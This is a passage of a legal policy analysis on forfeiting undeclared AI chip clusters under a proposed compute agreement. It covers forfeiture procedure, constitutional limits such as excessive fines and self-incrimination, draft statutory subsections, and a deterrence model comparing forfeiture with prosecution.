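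A claim must identify the property, state the claimant's interest in it and be made under oath. This is routine for the leasing company and the lender but riskier for the start-up, because swearing that it had the chips would help prosecutors prove that it hid them. The start-up can ask the court to pause the civil case during a related criminal investigation if continuing would burden its right against self-incrimination. As a company, it probably has no such right, but its founder might if the founder also filed a claim. The government can also get a pause if the exchange of evidence in the civil case would harm a prosecution, and the chips keep aging during either kind of pause.

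Once someone has filed a claim, the government has 90 days to file a forfeiture complaint, return the chips, or both obtain an indictment that seeks their forfeiture and take steps to keep custody of them. Supplemental Rule G, the federal court rule for in rem forfeiture, requires the complaint to be verified, meaning that someone swears to it (U.S. Reports prints the 2006 text). The government can file before it has all its evidence, because CAFRA lets it use what it finds afterward.

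The government may also have a choice of court. In its complaint against the two shipping containers, the Justice Department sued in Washington, D.C., although the alleged exporters were in South Africa. It argued that part of the violation took place in Washington because the exporters had failed to get licenses from agencies there. The owner of an undeclared cluster in California would have failed to file a declaration with the Commerce Department, which is also in Washington, so prosecutors could probably avoid the Ninth Circuit, or any other circuit whose precedents they disliked.

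Rule G also requires the government to advertise the case, which it can do by posting a notice on an official website for 30 consecutive days, according to the text at CustomsMobile. After filing a claim, claimants have 20 days to file an answer under CAFRA but 21 under the rule as reproduced in Justia's *Rule G*, so a prudent lawyer will use the shorter period.

### Who has to prove what

Under CAFRA, the government has to prove that the chips are more likely than not forfeitable. The draft clause requires it to show that they formed a covered cluster and that nobody had declared them by the deadline. A Commerce Department official can testify that the 64 serial numbers are not in the register, and the agents' photographs show the chips side by side. If the government also seeks to forfeit the network switches on the ground that they were used to help commit a crime, it has to show a substantial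 connection between the switches and the offense.

Customs law is much harder on owners because section 1615 of title 19 of the U.S. Code puts the burden of proof on the claimant once the government shows probable cause for the suit. Before CAFRA, Congress applied this rule well beyond customs cases. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2000) defended the rule when Donald Ford asked the Supreme Court to review a forfeiture.

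The difference in burden of proof hardly matters for 64 chips in one cage, because the evidence is clear. It could decide the case if the start-up had split up the chips and agents had found only one lot of 16. Suppose the agents have an invoice for 64 chips with illegible serial numbers. Under CAFRA, a judge who thinks it equally likely that these 16 came from somewhere else must rule against the government. Under section 1615, the invoice might be enough for probable cause, in which case a judge with the same doubt would rule against the start-up.

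CAFRA's rule is better for a surrender law. The government will hold the register and can require sellers to report serial numbers, so it should usually have the evidence. If it still can't connect a chip to a cluster, it has probably kept poor records, and owners should not lose their chips because of that.

If the government wins, its title under section 981(f) dates back to the act that made the property forfeitable, which here is the start-up's failure to meet the deadline. Anyone who buys the property after that gets no title unless they qualify as an innocent owner. Customs law has a similar rule, and after an administrative forfeiture the government takes the goods free of nearly all liens.

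### Holding the chips before trial

The start-up gets no hearing before the raid. In 1985, police found about 89 pounds of marijuana at James Good's home in Hawaii, and more than four years later the federal government seized the house without warning him. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the Supreme Court held that this violated due process, because the owner of land or a building is ordinarily entitled to notice and a hearing before it is seized. The Court contrasted the house, which would still be there after a hearing, with the yacht in its 1974 case, which the owner could have sailed away. Chips are much more like the yacht, since eight servers fit in a van. The draft clause doesn't cover buildings, so it avoids the problem in *Good*.

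An early hearing after the seizure isn't guaranteed either. In February 2019, Alabama police took cars belonging to Halima Culley and Lena Sutton after finding drugs in them while other people were using them. Both women got their cars back, but it took more than a year. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that due process requires a timely forfeiture hearing but no separate, earlier hearing on whether the police may keep the property in the meantime. *Your car can be guilty, even when you're not* (Rogers, 2026) cites a study of Alabama cases in which roughly 25 percent involved owners who were never charged.

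Timeliness depends on the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the owner asked for a faster hearing, and how much the delay hurt the owner's case. In a 1983 customs case, the Court accepted an 18-month wait for the government to sue, so a chip owner who waits six months would probably lose on this point. The law may still change after *Culley*, however. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed with the result but questioned whether much of modern civil forfeiture is constitutional. Counting the three dissenters, five justices have serious doubts about modern civil forfeiture.

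For now, owners must rely on 18 U.S.C. § 983(f), which does not apply to cases under the customs carve-out. A claimant can get property back until trial by showing a right to possess it, sufficient ties to the community and substantial hardship, such as being unable to run a business. The hardship must outweigh the risk that someone will hide, damage or sell the property. The agency has 15 days to respond to a request, and a court then normally has 30 days to decide a petition. If the start-up filed its claim and request the day after the raid, it could have a ruling by late April.

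The start-up would almost certainly lose, since it has already hidden these chips once. A court also cannot release property that is evidence of a violation or is likely to be used for more crimes. The leasing company has a better case, but it might not have a right to possess the chips until it cancels the lease.

The chips could run in a monitored facility while the case continues, a compromise that would not work for a car. The leasing company would rent them to a new customer, and the court would hold the rent for whoever wins. The other governments would know where the chips were. The evidence is mostly in the inventory and the copied data, so the hardware need not be kept in storage.

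For a large working cluster, freezing the chips in place and installing monitors is probably better than a raid. If inspectors suspect that a cloud company has hidden 500 chips in a hall serving hundreds of customers, pulling out servers would hurt innocent customers. Section 983(j) lets a court freeze property in place and appoint a custodian. Before the government sues, it can get such an order for 90 days by showing at a hearing that it will very probably win and that the chips might otherwise disappear. In an emergency, a judge can issue a 14-day order without telling the owner.

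### How a case can fail

Some cases will fail because the chips in the cage are not the ones involved in the offense. Suppose the start-up sells its 64 undeclared chips in January and installs 64 others, which it declares. If the chips were cash, the government could take the replacements under section 984 of title 18, which lets it forfeit identical property found in the same place within a year of the offense, without tracing it. But the section covers only cash, bank deposits, bearer instruments and precious metals. Until 2000 it listed "other fungible property", which might have included H100s, but CAFRA replaced those words with "precious metals".

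Congress could add AI chips to the list, but it would need to exclude chips that belong to someone else. Otherwise, a lessor that had properly declared its hardware could lose it because of an earlier customer's misconduct. The benefit would also be limited, because taking 64 declared chips would punish the start-up without recovering the 64 missing chips that matter for the agreement. A court order requiring the start-up to disclose its buyer would be more useful.

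A missed deadline can lead to a demand for the chips' return, and the consequences depend heavily on which deadline the government missed. If it sends its notice late, it normally has to return the property but can start again. If it sues late, it has to release the property and can never bring a civil forfeiture case over the same offense. Customs law has no equivalent penalty. In *Good*, the Supreme Court also declined to require courts to dismiss a case because officials had ignored customs law's instructions to act promptly, as long as the government had sued within the limitation period.

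CAFRA's stricter penalty is worth keeping, but its exception for property that is illegal to possess covers late notices but not late lawsuits. If the government sues late, section 983, read literally, could require agents to return 64 chips to the unmonitored cage. The draft clause's rule on returning chips should override that requirement.

If agents search unlawfully, a claimant can ask the judge to exclude what they found, because the Supreme Court's decision about McGonigle's Plymouth allows this in forfeiture cases. Federal appeals courts have generally let the government continue if it can prove its case with independent evidence. Such evidence may not exist for a car full of untaxed liquor, but for chips it could include a seller's report of 64 serial numbers, a delivery note with the data center's address and a register that lists none of the chips. Good sales records therefore protect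 the government's case after an unlawful search, although it would still need evidence that the chips had stayed together.

The most likely failure is that the government wins chips that are no longer worth much. Suppose that H100s lose half their value every two years. By October 28, when the answer is due, the 64 chips would have lost about $400,000 in value. If the trial ended two years later, they would be worth about $800,000, a third less than the loan they secure. This would happen without anyone making a mistake, and the loss would go unnoticed until the sale.

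Customs law has a partial remedy in 19 U.S.C. § 1612, which lets the government sell goods early if keeping them would greatly reduce their value. The agency decides on sales below the $500,000 ceiling, and the United States attorney has to ask a court to approve those above it. The proceeds then replace the goods in the forfeiture case, as they did with the seized king crab. A leasing company should usually prefer $1.9 million in a court account to an old server in 2029. A sale would also put the chips back in use. An owner who wants the hardware could object, so renting it out until trial is a reasonable alternative.

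### Selling, keeping or destroying the chips

Under ordinary forfeiture law, a customs officer normally auctions the goods after an administrative forfeiture and puts the proceeds, minus expenses, into the Customs Forfeiture Fund. The Treasury can also keep the property for official use, or give it to another federal agency, a police force that helped, or the Civil Air Patrol. Section 981(e) gives federal agencies similar choices. The Congressional Research Service reports that agencies pass on hundreds of millions of dollars a year this way, in addition to what they share among themselves.

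The draft agreement would rule out an open auction, because chips above the threshold could go only to a declared facility. A sale to a company with such a facility should be straightforward, because Scher and colleagues propose a presumption that transfers within and between member states may go ahead. A federal agency that kept chips, or a police department that received eight servers as its share, would also have to house them in a declared facility.

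Destruction would be more complicated under the draft than it is now. Customs law lets the Treasury destroy forfeited goods if a sale would not cover its costs, or if it is illegal to sell or use them, and sending them to a scrapyard is enough. The draft would require the technical body to approve the method, someone to oversee the work, and the government to file a destruction certificate. Nobody could salvage parts without permission. Given the cost, the government should destroy chips only when they are obsolete, when nobody with a monitored facility wants them, or when the agreement requires a smaller total stock.

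The ordinary rules should also change because an agency funded partly by forfeiture proceeds has an incentive to pursue the newest chips, which sell best, and to avoid destroying any. Other governments might suspect that American agents were choosing cases for profit. The FAIR Act would send the proceeds to the Treasury's general fund, and a chip law should do the same after paying innocent lienholders. Congress would then have to budget for storage and for rewards to informants. It already does this for rewards under 22 U.S.C. 401, which can be paid only from money it has specifically appropriated.

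The FAIR Act would remove the words in section 981(e) that let agencies keep forfeited property or transfer it to other federal agencies. If the Act became law, the government might have to sell chips that it would rather use for public research in a monitored facility, unless the chip law had its own disposal rules.

The following subsections would add these changes to the draft clause:

> (j) *Courts and deadlines.* Only a court may order the forfeiture of chips from a covered cluster, whatever they are worth. The government shall notify owners within 60 days of the seizure. It shall sue within 90 days of the first claim, or within 180 days of the seizure if nobody files one. Section 983 of title 18 sets the grounds for extending these deadlines and the consequences of missing them.
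>
> (k) *Custody.* Commerce Department agents may seize chips under section 981(b) of title 18. They shall take the chips directly to a monitored facility or secure them in place under monitoring. Despite section 983, the government may release or return chips from a covered cluster only to a monitored facility.
>
> (l) *Use before judgment.* At the request of the government or a claimant, the court may order the chips sold to the operator of a monitored facility or rented out within one. The court shall hold the money for whoever wins.
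>
> (m) *Disposal.* The government may keep forfeited chips in a monitored facility, sell them to the operator of one, or destroy them under supervision and obtain a certificate. After the payments in subsection (i), any money left goes to the Treasury's general fund.

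## Constitutional limits on forfeiting undeclared hardware

Even if the government meets every deadline and proves its case, the start-up can argue that the Constitution forbids the forfeiture. It could object that forfeiting $2 million of chips is an excessive fine for not filing a form, that the declaration would have been self-incriminating, or that a forfeiture and a prosecution together punish it twice. The excessive-fine argument is the most serious threat to a surrender law, because the man who won the leading Supreme Court case had also failed to declare his property.

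### When a forfeiture counts as a fine

The Eighth Amendment bans "excessive fines". In 1993, *Austin v. United States* settled whether this ban limits civil forfeiture. Richard Austin had sold two grams of cocaine at his auto body shop in South Dakota, and the government sued to forfeit the shop and his mobile home. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a forfeiture is a fine if it serves even partly to punish. One of its reasons was that the drug forfeiture statute protected innocent owners, which suggested that Congress cared about the owner's guilt.

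The draft chip clause also spares owners who made an honest mistake or checked the register, so a court would probably conclude that it partly punishes other owners. A harsher clause without these protections would be more likely to fall outside the Eighth Amendment, but removing them would be a bad way to avoid its limits.

Congress should assume that forfeiting a hidden cluster is a fine. The government's best argument against this is that customs forfeitures have traditionally been remedial, a view the Court took in the emerald case. *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026) gives this argument some support. According to *Supplemental Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (John, Gedge and Greenberg, 2026), the Court applied *Austin* to a county's tax forfeiture in that case and found no fine. But an undeclared chip leaves no tax or duty unpaid, and putting the forfeiture clause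 in Title 19 would not change what it does.

The Court also declined to reconsider *Austin* in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019). Indiana had taken Tyson Timbs's $42,000 Land Rover after he sold a small amount of heroin, an offense with a maximum fine of $10,000. The state asked the Court to exempt civil forfeitures from the Excessive Fines Clause, which would have meant abandoning *Austin*, but the Court held only that the clause binds the states. The clause already bound the federal government, so for a federal chip law, *Timbs* matters mainly because it left *Austin* in place.

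### The $357,144 that nobody declared

On June 9, 1994, customs inspectors at the Los Angeles airport searched the luggage of Hosep Bajakajian and his family, who were leaving for Italy. Travelers may take any amount of cash out of the country, but they must report sums over $10,000. Bajakajian told the inspectors that he and his wife had $15,000 between them, but the family had $357,144, some of it in a case with a false bottom.

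Bajakajian pleaded guilty to failing to report the money. The trial judge found that he had obtained it lawfully and was taking it abroad to repay a lawful debt. Bajakajian had grown up in Syria's Armenian minority, and the judge attributed his silence to a distrust of governments. The statute required him to forfeit everything, but the judge thought that would be unconstitutional and ordered him to forfeit only $15,000. The Ninth Circuit went further and held that the government could never forfeit cash merely because nobody had reported it (Wallace, 1998, *Failure to Report Transport of Currency Out of the Country*). The court left the $15,000 order in place only because Bajakajian had not appealed.

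In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled against the government five to four. Justice Thomas's majority opinion held that a forfeiture is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offense. This standard favors the government. The Court chose it because setting punishments is mainly the legislature's job and judges can measure the gravity of a crime only roughly.

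The Court still struck down the forfeiture. Bajakajian's crime was "solely a reporting offense", unconnected to any other illegal activity. Under the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which recommend punishments based on the details of a case, he faced at most six months in prison and a $5,000 fine. The harm was also minimal. If the crime had gone undetected, the government would have lost only the information that the money had left the country. The Court did not decide whether $15,000 was a fair amount. Justice Kennedy, dissenting, called the decision "disturbing" and noted that the Court had never before struck down a fine as excessive.

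The government had argued that early customs laws forfeited undeclared goods in full, even when the owner's offense was minor. Thomas answered that those forfeitures were civil actions against the goods themselves, which courts had traditionally not regarded as punishment. The forfeiture of Bajakajian's cash, by contrast, was part of a criminal sentence and required a conviction.

A civil suit against 64 chips looks more like the old customs cases, as the government would certainly argue. But Thomas added in a footnote that the tradition does not protect every modern civil forfeiture. If a statute is even partly punitive, *Austin* applies whether the government sues a person or a thing.

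### Congress makes concealment the crime

Congress responded in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 by creating the offense of bulk cash smuggling, 31 U.S.C. 5332. It covers anyone who knowingly conceals more than $10,000 and tries to take it across the border, intending to evade the reporting requirement. The maximum prison term is five years, the same as for failing to report, and all the money involved is forfeitable. Congress wrote in the law's findings that hiding cash in this way does the same harm as smuggling goods. A House committee wrote in its report that a more serious offense should let full forfeitures survive "in most cases".

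Congress has mostly succeeded in making forfeitures of smuggled cash easier to uphold. In *United States v. Jose* (2007), Judge Sandra Lynch upheld the forfeiture of $114,948 that Otilio Jose had hidden in sneakers and bed sheets on his way from Puerto Rico to St. Maarten. He had declared only $1,400 and said he had found the money in a hotel's trash. Lynch wrote that Congress had "tipped the forfeiture equation" toward the government. The trial judge had not found that the money came from crime, but Jose had the burden of showing that the forfeiture was excessive, so the doubt counted against him. Lynch also concluded that the loss could not deprive Jose of his livelihood, since by his own account the money had never been his.

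The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in a civil case. Alain Cyr, a Canadian, flew to Los Angeles with $132,245 that he did not report, and a deputy sheriff found it in his car nine days later. Smith (2014), in *United States v. Cyr*, weighed the nature of the crime, any link to other illegal activity, the other penalties available and the harm. He called the harm from not reporting the cash "minimal", as in *Bajakajian*, and the harm from smuggling it "far greater".

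But neither case shows that relabeling an offense is enough. Lynch said she would have upheld the forfeiture even under the old reporting law. Smith relied on the trial judge's finding that Cyr's money was probably connected to drugs, and left open whether every violation of section 5332 does significant harm. The Sixth Circuit had already said, in a footnote Lynch quotes, that the new wording was not "a meaningful change". A real test of the statute would be a traveler who deliberately hides lawful money, the case most like a start-up that hides chips to run a chatbot.

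### An airplane and a six-pack

The Supreme Court may soon decide how much weight Congress's view of an offense should carry. In 2012, police stopped Alaskan pilot Ken Jouppi before he could fly a passenger and her beer to Beaver, a village that bans alcohol. Jouppi was fined $1,500 and sentenced to three days in jail. State law also required him to forfeit the plane, a $95,000 Cessna, and the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture in *Jouppi v. State* (Pate, 2025). Riker Danzig's *The U.S. Supreme Court Will Decide How Courts Measure an Excessive Fine* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that the Alaska court judged the offense in general terms. The court reasoned that importing even a six-pack causes grave harm in rural Alaska, and that the legislature had decided this harm justified taking the aircraft.

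In *Jouppi v. Alaska* (2026), the Supreme Court is considering whether courts may judge an offense's gravity in the abstract like this or should look at what the particular owner did. The justices heard argument on December 1 and seemed deeply divided, according to NPR's *Supreme Court justices seem split over fine for a beer-carrying plane* (2026). Justice Alito suggested deferring to the legislature. Justice Gorsuch objected that a pilot could lose his plane and his livelihood over one beer. Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett asked about missing facts, so the Court might return the case to Alaska without a clear answer. A decision is likely by early July 2027.

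| Case | What the owner would lose | Maximum fine used for comparison | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bajakajian* (1998) | $357,144 in unreported cash | $5,000 | 71 | Excessive |
| *Jose* (2007) | $114,948 in hidden cash | $30,000 | 3.8 | Upheld |
| *Cyr* (2014) | $132,245 in hidden cash | $50,000 | 2.6 | Upheld |
| *Jouppi* (Alaska, 2025) | A $95,000 airplane | $10,000 | 9.5 | Upheld; under review |

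Courts compared the forfeiture with the maximum fine under the Sentencing Guidelines in the three cash cases and with the statutory maximum in the Alaska case. They do not apply a fixed ratio. Smith cites an earlier Ninth Circuit decision that upheld a payment nearly ten times the Guidelines fine.

The federal government argued on Alaska's side (Supreme Court docket *No. 25-246*, 2026). Both governments contend that taking the instrument of a crime is inherently proportionate. In a critical account of the argument, law professor Somin points out that the Court has never exempted such property (*Thoughts on Today's Supreme Court Excessive Fines Clause Oral Argument*, 2026). Alaska conceded at the argument that forfeiting the plane is a fine.

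Even if Alaska wins on this point, the argument might not apply to chips. Jouppi needed an airplane to fly beer to Beaver. But a person does not use chips to avoid filing a form about them, just as Bajakajian did not use his cash to avoid reporting it. The government would have a better argument if it showed that the start-up had used the chips for a forbidden training run.

### A late form and a hidden cage

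To compare the two kinds of violation, suppose the start-up owns all 64 chips outright. In the mild version, it files an accurate declaration on day 130, ten days late. Agents announced an inspection on day 125, so the draft clause's protection for late declarations does not apply. The start-up knew the deadline and missed it, which probably isn't a reasonable mistake under subsection (f).

Forfeiting $2 million for this would probably be excessive. As in *Bajakajian*, the property was legal to own, the offense was a missing report and nobody had hidden anything. If Congress also copied the chemical weapons law's $5,000 civil penalty for willful failures, the forfeiture would be 400 times the fine for a worse violation.

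The government could reply that information about chips matters more than information about one traveler's cash, because the agreement depends on a complete count. No court has considered this argument. It is a good one, but it is weak on these facts because the count was wrong for only ten days. On the assumptions used by Scher and colleagues, in ten days 64 H100s could do about a twentieth of the computing needed to reach the upper training limit. They could pass the lower limit in under two days, but the government would have to show some evidence that they had.

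In the serious version, the start-up changes the labels on its servers, tells the data center that they store backups, and runs them for six months before agents arrive. A court would probably uphold forfeiture of all 64 chips, because the start-up deliberately defeated the inspections and ran the cluster long enough to reach the upper limit. If Congress made knowing concealment a felony, the general federal maximum fine for an organization would be $500,000, a quarter of the chips' value. The burden of proof would also favor the government, because 18 U.S.C. 983(g) requires the claimant to prove that a forfeiture is grossly disproportional. A start-up that kept no records of its training would struggle to prove this, much as Jose did.

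The owner's best argument would be that it ran only a lawful chatbot. The government could answer that concealment is itself the harm, because other governments cannot distinguish a secret chatbot from a secret training run and may stop complying if they suspect cheating. Congress should put that reasoning in the statute's findings and direct the Sentencing Commission to write a guideline for concealment with penalties that increase with the number of chips, since courts give the Guidelines more weight than the statutory maximum. A start-up might also argue that the chips are its livelihood, an argument Jose could not make, but it could rent computing power in a monitored facility and stay in business.

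A law that works only if courts judge offenses in the abstract would be risky while *Jouppi* is undecided. Section 983(g) requires courts to compare the forfeiture with "the gravity of the offense giving rise to the forfeiture", which fits either approach. The chip law should therefore require courts to consider the claimant's own conduct. This would also help the leasing company in the original example. If it failed to check the register but hid nothing, losing its $800,000 share might be excessive even though the start-up deserved to lose far more.

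When a forfeiture is excessive, section 983(g) requires the court to reduce or eliminate it. The trial judge in *Bajakajian* let the government keep about 4 percent of the cash, and the same share of this cluster would be fewer than three chips. Unlike with cash, the government would still need to know where the other 61 chips are. An order to move them to a monitored facility would leave the owner with title and is much harder to describe as a fine.

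> (n) *Excessive forfeiture.* In deciding whether a forfeiture is excessive, the court shall consider what the claimant did and knew, how long the chips went undeclared, and what they were used for. If the forfeiture is excessive, the court shall reduce it and order the remaining chips moved to a monitored facility.

### Declarations that would incriminate the owner

The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. A compulsory declaration can violate this protection, and the Supreme Court once severely weakened a federal registry for this reason.

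In the 1960s, federal law required people to register machine guns, sawed-off shotguns and similar weapons, unless they had made or acquired them in compliance with other rules. The duty fell mainly on people who had broken those rules, so registering amounted to a confession. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that someone who properly claimed the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination had a full defense to prosecution for failing to register such a gun or for possessing an unregistered one.

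Congress rewrote the law within the year and limited how prosecutors may use registration details. The person who makes, imports or transfers a gun must now register it. *United States v. Freed* (1971) upheld the new law in a case about unregistered hand grenades. The Court also rejected the defendants' argument that the information might incriminate them in future crimes, because the privilege does not cover crimes that someone has yet to commit.

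On the same day, the Court extended the privilege to some forfeitures. In *United States v. United States Coin and Currency*, the government wanted to keep $8,674 that agents had taken from a gambler, Donald Angelini, who had not registered or paid a tax on gambling. The Court had already held that gamblers could refuse to register, since gambling was illegal almost everywhere. It now held that the privilege also applied when the government sued the money instead of the gambler, because the forfeiture law was aimed at people significantly involved in crime.

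Most chip owners could not rely on these cases. Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, a rule settled since 1906. Individuals do have the privilege, but the start-up's founder would not confess to anything by listing lawfully bought chips before the deadline. The duty to declare would apply to every owner of a large cluster, most of whom have done nothing wrong. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Court upheld a law that made drivers stop after an accident and give their names, and the lead opinion stressed that the law applied to drivers in general rather than to a group suspected of crimes.

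The privilege against self-incrimination would matter for individuals whose chips are linked to a crime. Suppose a man bought 24 H100s from a smuggler and owns them in his own name. Declaring them would give prosecutors the serial numbers and lead them to the sale. Without immunity, he could plausibly claim the privilege, refuse to declare, and cite *Haynes* in his defense if agents found the chips. He could also cite *Coin and Currency* against the forfeiture. The government would reply that the chip clause is regulatory and takes property regardless of guilt, but the protections for blameless owners weaken that reply, as they do under *Austin*. No court has applied these cases to a register of property that is legal to own in small numbers.

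Late declarations raise a similar difficulty. Subsection (c) protects an owner who declares late from losing the chips, but not from prosecution. If missing the deadline is also a crime, filing a late form is close to signing a confession. An individual with good legal advice might not file, which would defeat the purpose of allowing late declarations.

The government can address this by granting immunity, the scope of which is largely settled. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Court held that the government can compel testimony if it promises not to use what the witness says or any evidence derived from it. It does not have to promise never to prosecute. Agents can still charge the man with 24 chips if they can prove the smuggling from a supplier's records that they obtained independently. They would have to show that the evidence was independent, so the register's staff should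 keep a log of who looks up which declarations and when.

The government would also have to share the register with the coalition's technical body. An owner might fear that a foreign prosecutor would see it, but under *United States v. Balsys* (1998), fear of prosecution abroad does not support the privilege against self-incrimination.

The immunity should cover forfeiture based on the chips' earlier history as well as prosecution. If the government could use the man's declaration to forfeit his chips as smuggled goods, he would have no reason to file one, and he might be able to refuse under *Coin and Currency*. Companies should get the same protection, although the Constitution does not require it, because a company holding smuggled chips faces the same choice. The drawback is that some people who bought smuggled chips would keep them, though only in a monitored facility.

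> (o) *Use of declarations.* The government may not use a declaration, or evidence derived from one, to prosecute the individual who filed it for earlier or concurrent conduct, including a failure to declare on time. It also may not use either to forfeit the declared chips for that conduct. These rules do not protect a false declaration or prevent the return of stolen chips to their owner.

Congress could still charge a modest late fee to encourage owners to file on time. In *United States v. Ward* (1980), an oil operator had to report a spill, and the government used the report to impose a $500 penalty. The Court allowed this because the penalty was civil, not criminal. A fee close to the value of the chips would be much harder to defend as a civil penalty.

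### Suing the chips and prosecuting the owner

The Fifth Amendment also bars trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offense. If prosecutors try the start-up's founder for concealment and then sue for the chips, the founder may object that the suit is a second punishment if the jury convicted, or that the government has already lost if it acquitted.

It is settled law that the government can seek civil forfeiture of property after its owner is acquitted of a related crime, and a chip statute would not change that rule much. In *United States v. One Assortment of 89 Firearms* (1984), a jury had acquitted Patrick Mulcahey, who argued entrapment, of dealing in guns without a license. The government then sued to forfeit the guns, and the Supreme Court unanimously let the suit proceed. It reasoned that an acquittal shows only that the jury had a reasonable doubt, while forfeiture requires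 less proof. The Court also regarded the forfeiture as a civil measure to keep guns away from unlicensed dealers.

In *United States v. Ursery* (1996), the Supreme Court held that civil in rem forfeiture is generally not punishment for the purposes of double jeopardy. Police had found marijuana growing near Guy Ursery's house in Michigan, and he paid $13,250 to settle a forfeiture suit against the house before a jury convicted him of growing the drug. The Court ruled that the settlement did not bar the prosecution. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Double Jeopardy Clause applies only if a forfeiture is "so utterly punitive as to belie remedial classification".

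*Ursery* and *Austin* are awkward to reconcile. A forfeiture can be punishment under the Eighth Amendment, where it need only serve partly to punish, but not under the Fifth, where the owner needs very strong proof that Congress's civil label is wrong. The government can therefore defend the chip clause as civil when the founder objects to a second case, and also accept that a court must check whether the loss is excessive. The founder cannot prevent the second case, but can ask the court to count a heavy criminal fine when it decides whether the forfeiture is excessive.

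Congress can give this advantage away. Two years after the Mulcahey decision, it amended the gun forfeiture law so that the government generally has to return firearms when a jury acquits their owner. That makes sense for someone who may lawfully keep guns at home. A similar rule for chips would send 64 of them back to an unmonitored cage because prosecutors could not prove beyond reasonable doubt what the founder intended, even if nobody disputed that the chips were undeclared. A drafter who borrows from firearms law should leave that rule out and say so:

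> (p) *Related criminal cases.* An acquittal or the dismissal of criminal charges does not prevent a forfeiture under this section.

### Why a forfeiture does not require payment

An owner might argue instead that the government has taken private property and must pay for it. This argument fails if the forfeiture is valid, because the owner loses title as a result of a violation. The Supreme Court denied compensation even to Tina Bennis, who had not committed the violation that led to the forfeiture.

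The argument is stronger against the surrender duty itself. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a federal program required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, in some years for nothing. The Horne family refused, and the department fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, and added a penalty of just over $200,000. The Supreme Court held that the program took the raisins without fair payment and that the Hornes did not have to pay the fine.

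A chip owner could use *Horne* as a defense to forfeiture. If the law required owners to give the government their chips without payment, a court might hold that requirement unconstitutional and refuse to order forfeiture against an owner who disobeyed. Congress should therefore pay fair value to owners who have to give up title. The draft clause only requires owners to move their chips, so they would keep title, but a judge may still treat an order to put the chips in somebody else's building as physical control. No court has ruled on a duty of this kind. The government would be safer if it paid the moving costs and let owners keep using their chips remotely.

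A duty to declare chips is less vulnerable to constitutional challenge than a duty to move them, because filing a form transfers no property. Subsection (a) makes failure to meet either duty a separate ground for forfeiture. Prosecutors should plead the missing declaration whenever they can, so that their case survives even if a court strikes down the order to move the chips.

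## Comparing the deterrent effect of forfeiture and prosecution

Even a law that survives every constitutional challenge would fail if owners thought hiding chips was worth the risk. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker modeled a would-be offender as comparing the gain from an offense with the punishment multiplied by the chance of suffering it. With plausible numbers, prosecution deters hiding chips slightly better than forfeiture does, and the two together deter it much better than either alone.

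### One owner's choice

Suppose the start-up owns its 64 chips outright and is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average result in money. Let U be the value of using the chips secretly for the rest of their working life, say $3 million, and let C be the value the owner gets by surrendering them, say $2 million. C could be a government payment or, under the draft clause, which leaves the owner with title, the value of using the chips remotely in a monitored facility. If nobody finds the chips, the owner gains U − C, or $1 million, by hiding them rather than surrendering them.

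Let p be the chance that agents find the chips. If the only sanction is forfeiture, an owner who hides them gets U with probability 1 − p and otherwise gets nothing. The owner does better by surrendering them if C is greater than (1 − p)U, or equivalently if p is greater than (U − C)/U, which is 33 percent here.

For prosecution, let q be the chance of a conviction once agents have found the chips, say 30 percent, and let S be the amount the founder would pay to avoid the sentence, say $10 million. If the government relies on prosecution alone, the owner loses the chips only on conviction. Let F be a civil fine of $4 million that the government imposes whenever it finds hidden chips.

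| Law | Average loss once agents find the chips | Owner surrenders if p is greater than | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture alone | U = $3 million | (U − C)/U | 33% |
| Prosecution alone | q(U + S) = $3.9 million | (U − C)/(q(U + S)) | 26% |
| Forfeiture and prosecution | U + qS = $6 million | (U − C)/(U + qS) | 17% |
| Forfeiture and a civil fine | U + F = $7 million | (U − C)/(U + F) | 14% |

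Each threshold is the gain from hiding divided by the average loss on discovery. A law with all three sanctions would have a threshold of 10 percent.

Forfeiture alone does not deter owners from hiding chips if they receive nothing for surrendering them. When C is zero, the threshold is 100 percent, because an owner who hides the chips and loses them ends up no worse off than one who surrendered them on the first day. This is a practical reason to pay owners or let them keep using their chips, apart from any duty under the Takings Clause.

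Forfeiture alone deters better than prosecution alone only if q, the chance of conviction, is less than U/(U + S), which is 23 percent here. That chance depends heavily on the owner. It is probably well above 23 percent for a founder who lives in California and has sent emails about relabeling the servers, but it may be close to zero if a foreign shell company rented the cage.

The need to prove intent lowers q and may also affect fines. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department is reportedly reluctant to impose civil fines on exporters without evidence that they knew about the violation. If officials treated hidden chips the same way, the fine in the table would be much less certain than it is in the model.

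The government can also make surrender more attractive. If C rose to $2.5 million, all four thresholds would fall by half, because the gain from hiding would be only $500,000. Paying for the move and providing good remote access could therefore deter hiding as much as doubling the chance of discovery would. But the government would have to offer the same terms to owners who would have surrendered anyway.

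### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that an owner who gets caught gets nothing from the chips, but an owner caught after two years has had two years of use. The table below shows how the thresholds change if the owner has enjoyed half the value before being caught, if surrender pays nothing, or if secret use is worth $20 million instead of $3 million. "Never" means that even certain discovery would not make surrender the better choice.

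| Law | Original example | Surrender pays nothing | Owner has had half the value | Secret use is worth $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture alone | 33% | Never | 67% | 90% |
| Prosecution alone | 26% | 77% | 29% | Never |
| Forfeiture and prosecution | 17% | 50% | 22% | 78% |
| Forfeiture and a civil fine | 14% | 43% | 18% | 75% |

Delay weakens the deterrent effect of forfeiture more than that of prosecution, because the government can take only the chips' remaining value, while a prison sentence is just as unpleasant if it comes two years later. If the owner expects to get two-thirds of the chips' value out of them before anyone checks, forfeiture alone cannot deter.

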